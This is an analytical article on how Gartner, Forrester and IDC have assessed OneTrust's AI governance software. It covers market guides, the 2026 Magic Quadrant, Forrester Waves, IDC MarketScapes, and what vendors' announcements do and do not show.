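# OneTrust in Gartner, Forrester and IDC reports on AI governance software

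## OneTrust and Gartner's AI TRiSM market guides

OneTrust is an Atlanta software company that built its business on privacy compliance, selling tools that help organisations track the personal data they hold and their duties under privacy law. Its products now also cover data governance, security and risk management. CybersecTools' directory entry *OneTrust, LLC* lists more than 14,000 active customers, a figure that probably comes from the company itself. Since 2023 OneTrust has also sold an AI governance platform, which inventories an organisation's AI systems, assesses their risks, and records and enforces policy on them.

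Gartner, Forrester and IDC are research firms that study technology markets and report on their vendors. Gartner entered the AI governance field before OneTrust did. In 2021 it published a guide to AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM), its term for a group of technical controls on an organisation's use of AI.

### The product of May 2023

OneTrust announced its AI Governance product on 18 May 2023. In the launch text, which Metro Atlanta CEO published as *OneTrust Introduces AI Governance Solution to Inventory, Assess, and Monitor AI Risk* (2023), OneTrust quoted Gartner and divided the product into three functions.

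The inventory was a central register of the customer's AI projects, models and data sets, whether built in-house or bought. It linked data sets to models so that staff could trace data back to its origin. For risk assessment, users checked each project against published frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST and the OECD's AI Principles. An existing OneTrust product searched the customer's data stores for sensitive or personal data that might lead to bias or a privacy breach. The software also generated compliance documents. For monitoring, the product connected to the registries and tools data scientists already used to manage their models, so that it could detect new or altered models, update the inventory, and alert staff to bias, falling accuracy or drift (a gradual change in a model's data or behaviour).

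This was a compliance product that took in information from the engineering side. The launch text does not mention blocking an AI system's actions while it runs, which Gartner would treat as a mandatory function less than two years later. In May 2023, OneTrust offered the product only to selected customers through an early-access programme and asked them for feedback to shape its development.

### What analyst firms sell, and to whom

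Contracts for research and advice brought in $5.1 billion of Gartner's $6.5 billion in revenue, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and served about 13,300 client enterprises. Most of the rest came from conferences and consulting. Gartner advises technology buyers, including heads of IT, legal and other departments, on choosing AI tools and governing data. It also advises technology companies on which products to back and how to price and sell them. Gartner (2025) lists investors as another audience for its market coverage.

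Gartner has a conflict of interest because it takes money from companies it assesses. Gartner itself says in its *FAQ* on vendor evaluations that being a client affects neither a vendor's inclusion nor its position, and its own ombuds office says that vendor clients get no early notice of upcoming research.

The reports are expensive, and access to them is restricted. A single Forrester evaluation of an unrelated market costs non-clients $2,995, according to thehuman2ai's *Forrester* (2026). Gartner forbids clients to share its research outside their own company unless they get approval to quote it or buy a reprint licence.

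Much of this material reaches the public through reprint licences. A vendor pays for the right to offer a particular report, sets up a web page for it, and collects visitors' contact details as sales leads. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* is one such page, with a form for business contact information. In November 2025, the trade publisher TechTarget offered a Gartner guide to the same market under the title *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market*.

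Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* requires vendors writing about the report to quote it word for word, use only passages about the market as a whole, and limit Gartner's research to 30% of the piece. Vendors may announce that Gartner included them, but they may not quote what it wrote about any particular company. Gartner's reprint guidelines extend this ban to a vendor's own profile. As a result, the same few sentences of market definition appear on many vendor sites, while the tables of vendors are available only through a form or a subscription.

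### Guides, quadrants, Waves and MarketScapes

Gartner writes a Market Guide when a market is too new and unsettled for useful comparison, or so mature that the products have become interchangeable. The guide defines the market, describes where it is heading and names some companies as examples, called Representative Vendors. Unlike some other analyst reports, it "does not rate or position vendors within the market", in Gartner's words. In *Market Guide Reprint Tips*, a help page for vendors that license the guides, Mavrakis advises them to present a listing as a sign of "market presence rather than a qualitative assessment".

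Vendors do not always follow that advice. ModelOp (2025), which sells AI governance software, announced its place in the 2025 AI TRiSM guide by saying that the report "highlights the top companies driving innovation". A Market Guide does not rank companies, so being listed as a Representative Vendor does not show that a company is better than those left out.

Unlike a market guide, a Magic Quadrant compares vendors. Gartner picks an established market, sets the conditions a vendor must meet to be included, and rates those that qualify on 15 weighted criteria in two groups. Ability to execute covers the product, the vendor's viability, its pricing and its customers' experience. Completeness of vision covers the vendor's understanding of the market and its plans for products, sales and new regions. Gartner uses the ratings to place each vendor in one of four quarters of a chart: Leaders, Challengers,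 Visionaries and Niche Players. It defines Visionaries as vendors that share its view of how a market will develop but have a less proven ability to deliver. Gartner named OneTrust a Visionary in June 2026, in the first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms. A companion report, Critical Capabilities, compares the products by use case.

Forrester calls its equivalent the Wave and takes about 18 weeks to produce one. An analyst decides which vendors qualify and drafts criteria meant to differentiate them. The vendors then fill in a questionnaire, present their strategy, demonstrate the product and supply reference customers for Forrester to interview or survey. The analyst scores and weights the criteria, and each vendor falls into one of three categories: Leader, Strong Performer or Contender. Forrester reserves the right to evaluate vendors that decline to take part.

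IDC's MarketScape is also a two-axis chart with inclusion criteria, but its axes cover different periods. According to IDC's standard wording, which Salesforce reproduces, the capabilities score measures product and business execution in the short term, and the strategy score measures how well the vendor's plans fit customers' requirements over three to five years. IDC sorts vendors into Leaders, Major Players, Contenders and Participants, and draws each as a bubble whose size shows market share. The same label can mean different things at different firms, so a Contender is in the lowest band of a Forrester Wave but the third of four bands in a MarketScape.

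### Three editions of the AI TRiSM guide

Of these report types, Gartner has given AI TRiSM only the mildest, the Market Guide. Avivah Litan, an analyst with a background in cybersecurity and fraud, started Gartner's coverage of it, according to her Gartner staff profile, *Avivah Litan*.

Little public information is available about the 2021 edition. Plushcap's *Arize AI Listed In 2021 Gartner Market Guide*, a third-party summary of a vendor's blog post, reports that Gartner listed Arize AI as a "Representative Explainability Vendor". Arize sells software for observing machine-learning models and finding their faults. Gartner was evidently already grouping vendors by type of product, including explainability tools, which show why a model behaves as it does.

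The second edition came out on 16 January 2023, a date that Arize AI gives in announcing its second listing. By then Gartner had joined model monitoring to explainability. The guide's definition, which Seldon quotes, divides the tools into four categories:

- explainability and model monitoring;
- privacy;
- ModelOps, the running and management of models once they are in use;
- AI application security, which includes resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail.

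Gartner wrote this edition for data and analytics leaders and focused largely on the quality of models. It predicted that by 2026 organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement in their models' adoption, business goals and user acceptance.

Even companies listed in the categories did not always fit them well. Robust Intelligence (2023) welcomed its listing under explainability and model monitoring but argued against both in much of the same post. It objected that monitoring reveals a fault only after a model has failed in production, whereas its own product tested models throughout development and use. The company also quoted Litan's remark that the market was "still new and fragmented".

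Gartner replaced the four product categories with four layers of controls in the third edition, which IBM's page dates to 18 February 2025. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025), a security vendor's summary, is the fullest public account and describes the layers from the top down. AI governance covers cataloguing an organisation's AI systems, evaluating them before and after release, and keeping their documents and audit trails. Runtime inspection and enforcement checks and blocks what an AI system does while it is running. Information governance restricts AI systems to data that the organisation has classified and given them permission to use. Infrastructure and stack applies ordinary network, device and cloud security to AI.

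The Gartner passage reproduced in Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* describes the top two layers of this stack as new to AI and partly consolidating into a separate market segment, and the bottom two as traditional technology applied to AI. The vendors' quotations can be checked against Gartner's public abstract of the Japanese edition, *AI TRiSMのマーケット・ガイド* (Isoda, 2025), which also describes four layers, with the top two new and consolidating.

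By Mindgard's account, Gartner also set four mandatory features for products in this market:

- a catalogue of AI models, applications and agents;
- a map of the data used to train, tune and inform them;
- continuous evaluation;
- runtime inspection and enforcement.

Gartner nevertheless found that no single vendor dealt with every AI risk. It expected governance and runtime vendors to keep merging and large security companies to enter the market.

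Gartner's view of the risks had also shifted. According to Mindgard's summary, hacks of company AI remained uncommon, while oversharing of internal data was widespread. Monitaur quotes a prediction that through 2026 at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from breaches of an organisation's own policies rather than from malicious attacks. If so, software for setting and enforcing policy becomes more important relative to software for explaining how a model produces its outputs.

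The two schemes do not match one to one because the 2023 edition classified products and the 2025 edition classified controls. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from the published descriptions and is not Gartner's own mapping.

| Category in 2023 | Purpose of the tools | Nearest layer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability and model monitoring | Show how a model works; watch for drift, bias and data leaks | AI governance (continuous evaluation), partly runtime inspection and enforcement |
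| Privacy | Protect the data that models use | Information governance |
| ModelOps | Run and manage models in use | AI governance (catalogue) |
| AI application security | Protect models and applications from attack | Runtime inspection and enforcement; infrastructure and stack |

Gartner has since begun to cover parts of the AI TRiSM market separately. It published a report on AI governance platforms in November 2025, followed by the Magic Quadrant in June 2026. According to F5, Gartner's first quadrant for AI application security came out in September 2026. Gartner has also continued to use the AI TRiSM label. Mindgard cites Gartner research from January 2026 on well-funded AI TRiSM start-ups.

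### A privacy vendor in the two schemes

OneTrust launched its AI product four months after the second edition appeared. Any listing in the 2021 or January 2023 edition would therefore have been for other OneTrust software, most likely in the privacy category.

Even there, OneTrust's fit is doubtful. In the passages that Seldon quotes, Gartner advised readers to investigate and rank "available privacy technologies", and listed Enveil among the companies. Enveil's technology protects data during processing, which differs from keeping records of what a company does with personal data and whether the law allows it. But one vendor doesn't define the whole category, and OneTrust's tools for finding and classifying sensitive data might have qualified.

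The 2025 scheme suits a compliance vendor much better because its top layer includes work that had no category of its own in 2023, such as keeping an inventory, documenting assessments and maintaining an audit trail. OneTrust's register of May 2023 corresponds to Gartner's AI catalogue, its links between data sets and models to the data map, and its monitoring to continuous evaluation. OneTrust's data-discovery product belongs a little lower, in information governance. Gartner did include vendors from the data side. Proofpoint's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk and Security Management* attributes that company's listing to its tools for preventing data loss and checking data security, though this is Proofpoint's reading of Gartner's reasons.

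Runtime enforcement was OneTrust's weak point. AIShield describes its 2025 category as "AI Governance and Runtime Inspection and Enforcement", so Gartner seems to have combined the top two layers in its vendor list. OneTrust, whose strength was paperwork, would have shared that category with security firms that inspect AI traffic as it passes. OneTrust now advertises automated policy enforcement at runtime, but the page dates from November 2025 or later and doesn't show how much of this the product could do in February 2025.

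### Whether Gartner listed OneTrust

Whether OneTrust was a Representative Vendor in any of the three editions is unconfirmed. No copy of a vendor table has surfaced publicly, nor has any announcement by OneTrust that it was listed.

Other companies quickly announced their own listings. Two days after the 2025 edition appeared, *Credo AI Featured in 2025 Gartner Market Guide* (Singh and Sanders, 2025) publicised the listing of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Monitaur and ModelOp, which work in the same field, also announced theirs, as did the security company Lasso Security (2025). These listings show that Gartner considered AI governance software part of the market, which makes a OneTrust listing in 2025 plausible. But Daxa quotes Gartner describing the companies in the guide as "sample vendors", which means the guide does not list every suitable company.

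OneTrust's silence is some evidence that the market guides did not list it. The company publicised its place as a Leader in a 2026 Magic Quadrant that covered its third-party risk product, and it promoted both of Gartner's reports on AI governance platforms. Gartner's rules would also have let it mention an earlier Market Guide listing indefinitely. Still, a company may decide that an unranked listing is not worth a press release, and rivals' pages could not be expected to mention the listing, since the rules keep them from quoting what Gartner wrote about OneTrust.

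OneTrust's use of the term TRiSM doesn't show whether Gartner listed it in a market guide, since any vendor can adopt the term. On its page about the November 2025 report, OneTrust has a passage on "Connecting TRiSM and AI Governance" and presents its platform as a way to join the disciplines in the framework. The only recognition it claims there is in the report on AI governance platforms. IBM's download page similarly pitches two of its products in TRiSM terms without claiming a listing for either. The February 2025 edition is the only one that could have covered OneTrust's AI Governance product, and Gartner's clients can check its vendor table to see whether OneTrust is listed.

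## Gartner's reports on AI governance platforms, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Gartner treated AI governance as the top layer of AI TRiSM. On 4 November 2025 it published a separate Market Guide to AI governance software, and on 16 June 2026 it rated 13 vendors in the first Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms. It published a Critical Capabilities report on the same vendors' products the next day.

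All three reports include OneTrust. Gartner's public abstract of the Critical Capabilities report names the company, but the evidence for its Market Guide listing and its placement as a Visionary comes from vendors, mainly OneTrust itself.

### The Market Guide of November 2025

Monitaur's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide to AI Governance Platforms* lists the guide's six authors, led by Lauren Kornutick and including Avivah Litan, who had started Gartner's AI TRiSM coverage. By Monitaur's account, the guide distinguishes the new market from the neighbouring markets for governance, risk and compliance software, which companies use to manage their risks and legal duties in general, and data science platforms, which engineers use to build models.

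Gartner publicly repeats its definition of AI governance platforms in *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* on Peer Insights, its customer review site. Gartner defines them as tools that keep an organisation's AI in line with company policy, regulations and industry standards. They hold the organisation's trust, risk and security controls in one place and automate the approval of new AI uses. The definition covers AI that an organisation builds, AI embedded in software it buys, blends of the two, and AI tools that employees bring in.

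Gartner Peer Insights also lists eight mandatory features, updated in November 2025. Monitaur attributes four of them, with the same names, to the guide, so the whole list very probably comes from the guide.

| Mandatory feature | What the product must do |
|---|---|
| Automated policy compliance and enforcement at runtime | Manage AI policies centrally and enforce them through guardrails and access controls |
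| AI inventory or catalogue | Keep a searchable register of AI use cases, applications, agents and models, with their owners, versions and status |
| Risk management and regulations | Classify and assess AI risks against laws, standards and the organisation's own policies |
| Workflow and approvals | Automate reviews, risk assessments and formal sign-off |
| Data usage mapping | Track which data each AI system uses |
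| Evidence collection | Keep assessments, test results and records of how staff dealt with risks |
| Audit | Log actions taken in the platform and, where applicable, throughout an AI system's life |
| Interoperability | Exchange information with other governance, monitoring and security tools |

The AI TRiSM guide put runtime enforcement in a separate layer, but Gartner now required governance platforms to provide it themselves. Software that only keeps registers and assessments therefore does not meet the definition. Gartner was more lenient about data mapping, which a vendor can provide by connecting to a separate data governance product.

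No complete list of the guide's Representative Vendors is public. Airia (2025), which sells software for running and controlling AI agents, and Credo AI each announced that they were Representative Vendors. ModelOp (2025) said, less specifically, that it was "recognized".

OneTrust uses the same word and also changes the document's name. Its download page advertises OneTrust's recognition in a Gartner "Market Report for AI Governance Platforms". The lead author, month and subject match those of the Market Guide, so this is almost certainly the same document. OneTrust gives no reason for the different name, and a reader who sees only "Market Report" may not realise that Gartner did not rate the vendors in it.

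The guide did comment on individual companies. Jana (2025), in *Credo AI Recognized in the Gartner® Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms*, quotes a sentence in which Gartner says Credo AI's advisory programme sets the company apart. Gartner's rules forbid this kind of quotation. Gartner may have written a similar sentence about OneTrust, but OneTrust has not published one. Jana also reports that Gartner warned that many vendors claim to offer AI governance but cover only parts of an AI system's life cycle.

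### The first Magic Quadrant

According to Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*, Gartner found more than 100 vendors marketing AI governance capabilities and put 13 of them on its Magic Quadrant chart. Completeness of vision increases from left to right and ability to execute from bottom to top.

| Quadrant | Vision | Execution | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Higher | Higher | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
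| Challengers | Lower | Higher | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Higher | Lower | Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur, OneTrust |
| Niche Players | Lower | Lower | Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot, SAP |

*IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) announces IBM's place among the Leaders, and Truyo announced that it was also a Leader. Holistic AI describes itself as the only Challenger, and ModelOp, Credo AI and Monitaur announced that they were Visionaries. The placements of ServiceNow, Airia and the four Niche Players come from OneTrust's written description of the chart. A caption in IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* lists the same 13 companies but not their quadrants.

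In OneTrust's description, IBM is highest and furthest right, with ServiceNow and Truyo lower among the Leaders. OneTrust, Airia and ModelOp are close together in the upper part of the Visionaries' quadrant, with ModelOp slightly below the other two. Credo AI and Monitaur are lower. That would put OneTrust fairly close to the Leaders on ability to execute. But the description has no coordinates and misspells Relyance AI's name, so small differences in height are not very reliable.

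The field includes large business software suppliers, such as IBM, ServiceNow and SAP, and AI governance specialists, such as Credo AI and Monitaur. Like OneTrust, Relyance AI has a privacy business. Gartner Peer Insights describes its product as software for automated data privacy and compliance.

Gartner's inclusion criteria for this Magic Quadrant are not public. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* says only that 13 companies met them. Trustible (2026), another AI governance specialist, received an Honorable Mention but no place on the chart, and did not say why. The headline of its first press release nevertheless used "Recognized in" the Magic Quadrant, which Trustible changed to "Mentioned in" in a second release five weeks later.

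Microsoft's absence from the 13 vendors is more striking, because its Purview product had 11 customer ratings on Gartner Peer Insights, the most of the 54 products in the category. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing vendor lacked a required feature, had too few customers or failed some other test.

Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026) has no entry for the Magic Quadrant or the Critical Capabilities report up to 31 July, about six weeks after their publication. It does have an entry for *ServiceNow AI Control Tower Will Not End Agentic AI Sprawl*, a note about a product in this market from ServiceNow, one of the Leaders. Gartner published the note on 1 June, retracted it the next day and republished it on 15 June "following additional review from the vendor", one day before the Magic Quadrant came out. Gartner does not say what, if anything, changed in the note, and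 there is no evidence that the retraction affected ServiceNow's placement.

### What a Visionary placement means

OneTrust (2026) announced its placement on 22 June. On its download page for the Magic Quadrant, OneTrust says that Gartner named it a Visionary "citing its execution and vision". Only the mention of vision fits the placement, since Visionaries have relatively low ratings for execution.

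Vision here partly means agreement with Gartner about where the market is going. Credo AI quotes Gartner's predictions that by 2027 all sovereign AI laws will require AI governance and 75% of AI platforms will include governance features. If the second prediction is right, many companies will get some governance tools from their AI suppliers. An independent vendor such as OneTrust would then have to offer something those suppliers do not, most obviously control across several platforms. OneTrust advertises this, with connections to AI platforms from Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks and Google.

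The lower rating for execution is harder to explain, given OneTrust's thousands of customers. It may be lower because Gartner rates vendors within a single market, and OneTrust built its customer base in another. Of the two customers in OneTrust's announcement, the software company Blackbaud uses OneTrust to align its AI practices with the NIST framework, but Lumen Technologies uses it for privacy operations. Two customers are thin evidence, and the rating could equally reflect pricing, sales or the product itself.

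Some vendors read more into the Magic Quadrant than it can support. ModelOp's *A Visionary in AI Governance, Built for Industrialized AI Delivery* (2026) calls a debut as a Visionary uncommon for a first-time entrant, but this was the first edition, so every vendor in it was a first-time entrant. Credo AI treats the publication of a Magic Quadrant as the culmination of research into a mature market, whereas Gartner's Critical Capabilities report, as quoted by Holistic AI, refers to "the nascent state of the market" and finds that few products meet the full needs of large organisations. Placements in such a young market could change considerably by the next edition.

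A buyer who wants to know how well OneTrust's software handles a particular job would learn more from the Critical Capabilities scores.

### The Critical Capabilities report

The abstract of Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists the 13 products' vendors and the 13 capabilities that Gartner assessed. Eight of the capabilities correspond to the features required in November 2025, some under new names. The inventory became "AI Discovery and Registry", for example, and runtime enforcement became "Policy Management and Enforcement". Five had no counterpart among the mandatory features:

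- dynamic risk scoring, which updates a risk rating as an AI system or its use changes;
- AI usage reporting;
- AI value tracking;
- business-friendly user experience;
- ease of implementation.

The last two concern how easily an organisation can adopt the software, which matters because legal and compliance staff often have to use it alongside engineers.

Gartner also compared the products for four use cases: AI risk and compliance, AI security, AI governance operations, and AI agent governance. Credo AI argues that security software should inspect AI traffic and block attacks, and that governance platforms should use that software's signals. Credo AI has a commercial interest in this division of work, but buyers who agree with its argument would give the AI security scores less weight.

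OneTrust's scores are not public, because the abstract contains no vendor's scores and OneTrust has not announced its own. Other vendors published their favorable results. Holistic AI reports 3.90 out of 5 for AI risk and compliance, the highest score of the 13, and 3.81 for AI agent governance, a top-three score. ModelOp (2026) reports that it and IBM shared the highest score for AI agent governance, 3.97.

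If the vendors reported these figures correctly, OneTrust scored no more than 3.90 for risk and compliance and less than 3.97 for agent governance. There are no public scores for the other two use cases. OneTrust would have had good reason to advertise a first place in either, so its silence suggests it did not get one.

A product's scores can also differ from what its vendor's placement would suggest. Holistic AI, the Challenger, had the top score for risk and compliance, ahead of all three Leaders. ModelOp, a Visionary, matched IBM on agent governance. Readers therefore cannot tell from OneTrust's placement how its product compares with a Leader's for a given use case.

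### Strengths and cautions for OneTrust

Gartner's full Magic Quadrant lists strengths and cautions for vendors. Holistic AI and Truyo both mention their own when offering copies of the report, so Gartner presumably wrote some for OneTrust too.

In *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, Iyer (2026), a senior vice-president at OneTrust, reports two strengths that Gartner highlighted. One was the company's AI discovery and registry, its inventory feature. The other was support for workflows that run from the intake of a proposed AI use, through risk assessment and approval, to runtime enforcement. Iyer paraphrases Gartner on both points and gives no scores.

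The inventory is an unsurprising strength for OneTrust, whose 2023 product was built around a register. However, Holistic AI reports receiving the highest score for the same capability, so the inventory was not a clear advantage over every competitor.

Gartner reportedly credits OneTrust with runtime enforcement, which is more informative because the 2023 launch text did not mention any. This suggests that the product has moved beyond documentation, but not that its enforcement is especially good. OneTrust's press release mentions automated enforcement in customers' AI platforms, and also describes monitoring that flags drift, hallucinations and abnormal behaviour but leaves staff to intervene.

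Iyer also uses Gartner's names for several other capabilities, including dynamic risk scoring, evidence collection and data usage mapping. In these passages, OneTrust is describing its own product. Iyer attributes only the two strengths above to Gartner.

No Gartner caution about OneTrust is public. Iyer's post, the press release and the download page for the Magic Quadrant contain none, and Gartner's quotation rules keep competitors from publishing any. OneTrust has therefore selected what the public can see of Gartner's opinion of it. Readers can request the full Magic Quadrant from OneTrust through a form, and Gartner's clients can read it directly.

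Customer reviews are a partial substitute, although they express users' opinions, not Gartner's. OneTrust AI Governance had four ratings on Gartner Peer Insights by March 2026, averaging 4.5 out of 5. Reviewers liked how it fit with OneTrust's privacy and risk products, and one said it helped towards certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They complained about limited customisation, workflows that non-technical staff found complex without training, and dashboards that left users to prepare executive reports by hand. One review was mainly about regulating cookies, which is a privacy function.

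The product's average was 4 after seven ratings, still too few to judge its quality with much confidence. But the complaints overlap with two capabilities that Gartner scored, business-friendly user experience and ease of implementation. A buyer with access to the Critical Capabilities report could check whether Gartner's analysts found the same problems.

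## Forrester's and IDC's assessments of OneTrust

Forrester and IDC have both rated OneTrust highly in reports on privacy and compliance software. But Forrester left the company out of its 2025 Wave on AI governance. IDC assessed 20 AI governance vendors the same year, and there is no public sign that OneTrust was one of them. Gartner is the only one of the three firms known to have rated OneTrust in a comparison devoted to AI governance.

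### Forrester's Wave on AI governance

Forrester published its Wave on AI governance solutions in the third quarter of 2025, with Michele Goetz as lead author. Most of the public information about it comes from vendors and from Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025* (2025), a third-party summary.

According to Spotlight, Forrester expected these products to do two basic jobs, keeping an inventory of an organisation's AI and assessing its risks. Companies also use them to classify AI uses by risk, run compliance audits and fix what the audits find. Forrester had large programmes in mind, and its intended readers included organisations that wanted to release 50 or more models and applications a month, far more than a committee could review using a spreadsheet.

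Forrester evaluated 10 vendors on 19 criteria and disregarded features released after 14 May 2025. Collibra, a data governance company that Forrester rated a Strong Performer, lists the criteria. Thirteen concern the current product. Several describe compliance work, such as policy management, a catalogue of AI assets and two kinds of audit. Others are more technical, including ModelOps, testing and observability (following how an AI system behaves in use). The six strategy criteria are vision, innovation, roadmap, partners, adoption and pricing.

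Spotlight names Credo AI and IBM as the only Leaders, and both companies advertise the result. Credo AI reports the highest possible score in 12 criteria, including the asset catalogue, policy management, both audits and adoption. It claims no top score for ModelOps, observability, data governance or integration with other software, so even a Leader had room to improve technically.

Forrester seems to have favoured specialists. Credo AI quotes Goetz as writing that it "focuses on AI governance, full stop". Spotlight reports that Forrester told buyers to consider what a vendor did before it took up AI governance, because having started with governance as the core mission was the strongest predictor of a complete product. OneTrust started with privacy. IBM did not start with AI governance either, but Forrester still placed it in the top category.

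### Why Forrester left OneTrust out

Forrester's own explanation is not public. According to Spotlight, OneTrust had extended its privacy software to AI governance, but fell below Forrester's threshold for both "mindshare among enterprise clients" and product completeness.

Spotlight's explanation is second-hand, but it is probably close to Forrester's, because it also covers two other missing vendors and gives different reasons for each, which a generic summary would not. Alation, which sells data catalogues, released its AI governance features after the cut-off date. ModelOp had too little market presence and mindshare. Spotlight records an objection to the completeness of OneTrust's product, but not to that of ModelOp's.

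Mindshare here means how often Forrester's clients bring up a vendor in their enquiries, advisory sessions and consulting projects. OneTrust is well known to privacy teams, so the finding presumably means that few clients mentioned it when they asked about AI governance. That matters to Forrester, which wants to evaluate the products its clients are considering, but much less to a buyer who already has OneTrust on a shortlist.

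The finding on completeness should concern that buyer more, but Spotlight does not record what was missing. The gaps were most likely in the more technical criteria, since OneTrust's original product relied on connections to engineers' own tools to monitor models, but this is a guess.

Forrester had published a broader survey of the market, *The AI Governance Solutions Landscape, Q2 2025*, a few months earlier. ModelOp (2025) announced in April that it was one of the 22 vendors included. A Forrester Landscape gives an overview of a market and its vendors, much as a Gartner Market Guide does. The Wave covered only 10 vendors, so at least 12 of the 22, more than half, were left out of it. It is unconfirmed whether OneTrust was among the 22.

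### The privacy Wave of late 2025

In the fourth quarter of 2025 Forrester named OneTrust a Leader in its Wave on privacy management software. OneTrust reports that it had the highest score in both main categories, current offering and strategy, and the highest possible score in 22 criteria. It also reports top marks in seven of eight AI-related criteria:

- AI risk assessment;
- enforcement of controls for AI risk management;
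- AI model management;
- AI data pipeline management;
- AI third-party risk management;
- AI governance reporting and remediation;
- provision of AI agents and copilots.

OneTrust does not name the eighth. The last item on the list seems to be about AI features in the privacy software, so six of the seven top marks are for governing customers' AI.

These figures come from OneTrust, but BigID's account also supports the point that Forrester assessed AI governance in this Wave. BigID, also a Leader, reports that Forrester praised its evaluation of third-party AI risks and its controls on data sets used for AI.

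The two Waves' assessments of OneTrust are mostly compatible because they are intended for different buyers. Forrester apparently considered OneTrust's AI governance product incomplete, then gave the company nearly full marks for AI governance a few months later. Forrester's *Five Privacy Trends To Consider For Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026) reports that AI governance and AI risk now top privacy teams' priorities, and calls privacy management software "a good place to start". A product can be a very good starting point for a privacy team and still lack things that a company-wide AI programme needs.

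The criteria differed accordingly. Both Waves covered the management of models and their data, but the AI governance Wave also had separate criteria for observability, testing workflows and monitoring of AI use. None of these is among the seven criteria that OneTrust lists. Mindshare also would not have been an obstacle in the privacy Wave, since OneTrust made its name in that market.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The May cut-off fell at least four and a half months before the fourth quarter, and OneTrust was adding to its software that year. TechIntelPro's *OneTrust Hits AI Governance Milestones in 2025*, a trade-site summary of company news, mentions new software agents that automate risk assessments, but does not date them precisely enough to show whether they missed Forrester's cut-off. The privacy Wave presumably had its own cut-off, so the gap between the two versions of the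 product may have been smaller than the publication dates suggest.

OneTrust's top marks for model management and enforcement of controls are still hard to reconcile with an incomplete product, even allowing for a few months of development. The most likely explanation is that OneTrust was judged by different standards, since a model-management feature that is excellent for privacy software may be ordinary for software built to govern AI. Forrester's detailed scoring guides would show whether this is right, but they are not public. Without them, OneTrust's 5 for AI risk assessment cannot be compared with Credo AI's 5 for policy management, because the scores come from different Waves.

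### Forrester's reports in 2026

Forrester does not appear to have published another Wave on AI governance, but it has redefined the market as "responsible AI solutions", which it defines as software ensuring that AI models and systems are "explainable, accountable, and trustworthy". When it announced the research, Forrester complained that the market was crowded and that vendors used the label "AI governance" for very different products.

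The result was *The Responsible AI Solutions Landscape, Q2 2026*. RecordPoint's *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer* reports that the Landscape names 30 vendors, including RecordPoint, and covers nine uses and fifteen functions of the software. ModelOp (2026) also announced its inclusion, a year after being left out of the Wave. No complete list is public, and OneTrust has not announced a listing, so its inclusion is unconfirmed. A listing would not reverse the 2025 finding because, unlike a Wave, a Landscape does not score products.

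Forrester also covers AI governance as a feature of governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, another market in which OneTrust sells. Forrester (2026) evaluated 12 vendors for its GRC Wave in the second quarter of 2026. Some vendors included AI governance at no extra cost, some sold it as a fixed-price add-on, and others charged by the number of AI uses governed. Reference customers found the pricing confusing.

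Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: Governance, Risk, And Compliance Platforms, Q2 2026* (2026) lists the Leaders in that Wave as Diligent, LogicGate, Optro and Vanta, so OneTrust was either in a lower category or not included. Forrester's announcement names none of the 12 vendors.

### IDC's reports on AI governance

IDC published its first MarketScape on AI governance platforms in November 2023, two years before Gartner's first guide to that market. DataRobot (2023), which sells a platform for building and running AI, reports that IDC evaluated 10 companies and named DataRobot a Leader. Microsoft was also a Leader. Virtualization Review's *Microsoft Only Cloud Giant 'Leader' in AI Governance Research Report* (2023) adds that IDC covered IBM but not Amazon's or Google's cloud business, and that the full report cost $20,000.

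There is no public list of the 10 companies. OneTrust was probably not among them, since its AI product was still in an early-access programme in May 2023. But IDC's inclusion criteria for 2023 are not public either, so OneTrust's inclusion cannot be ruled out.

In 2025 IDC published two reports in another format, the ProductScape: one in January on AI governance platforms and one in May on platforms for governing generative AI. Holistic AI, which IDC included in the May report, explains that a ProductScape marks each product function as fully supported, partially supported, provided by a partner, planned or unsupported. It is unconfirmed whether either report covers OneTrust. If one does, its entry would be a useful check on Forrester's finding, because it would show which functions the product lacked around the time of Forrester's cut-off.

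IDC's second MarketScape followed in December 2025 and covered 20 vendors of "unified" AI governance platforms. In an excerpt licensed by Microsoft, IDC defines such a platform as an integrated set of tools, frameworks and processes for managing the whole life cycle of AI models in line with legal, ethical and organisational standards. The definition takes in traditional machine learning, generative AI and AI agents. To qualify, a vendor had to meet four conditions:

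- customers had been able to buy the platform, as one product family or a suite, for at least a year, although its controls for generative AI and agents could be newer;
- the vendor operated in North America and served at least one other region;
- at least 25 customers worldwide used the platform;
- the platform covered all three kinds of AI, through features already available or planned for 2025.

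OneTrust could probably have met these conditions. Its product was two and a half years old by then, and 25 users is a small number for a company with thousands of customers, although OneTrust does not publish a separate customer count for AI governance.

Whether IDC assessed OneTrust is unconfirmed. The excerpt profiles only Microsoft in its text, but it also reproduces IDC's chart, where readers can look for OneTrust's name. Other vendors' announcements identify a few more of the 20. IBM reports that it was a Leader, and Berman (2026) reports the same of Dataiku in *Dataiku named a Leader for Unified AI Governance in IDC Marketscape 2025-2026*. SUPERWISE (2025), which sells software for controlling AI in operation, announced that it was a Major Player. SUPERWISE gives a different document number from Microsoft's excerpt, but the subject, month and IDC analyst match, so it almost certainly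 means the same assessment.

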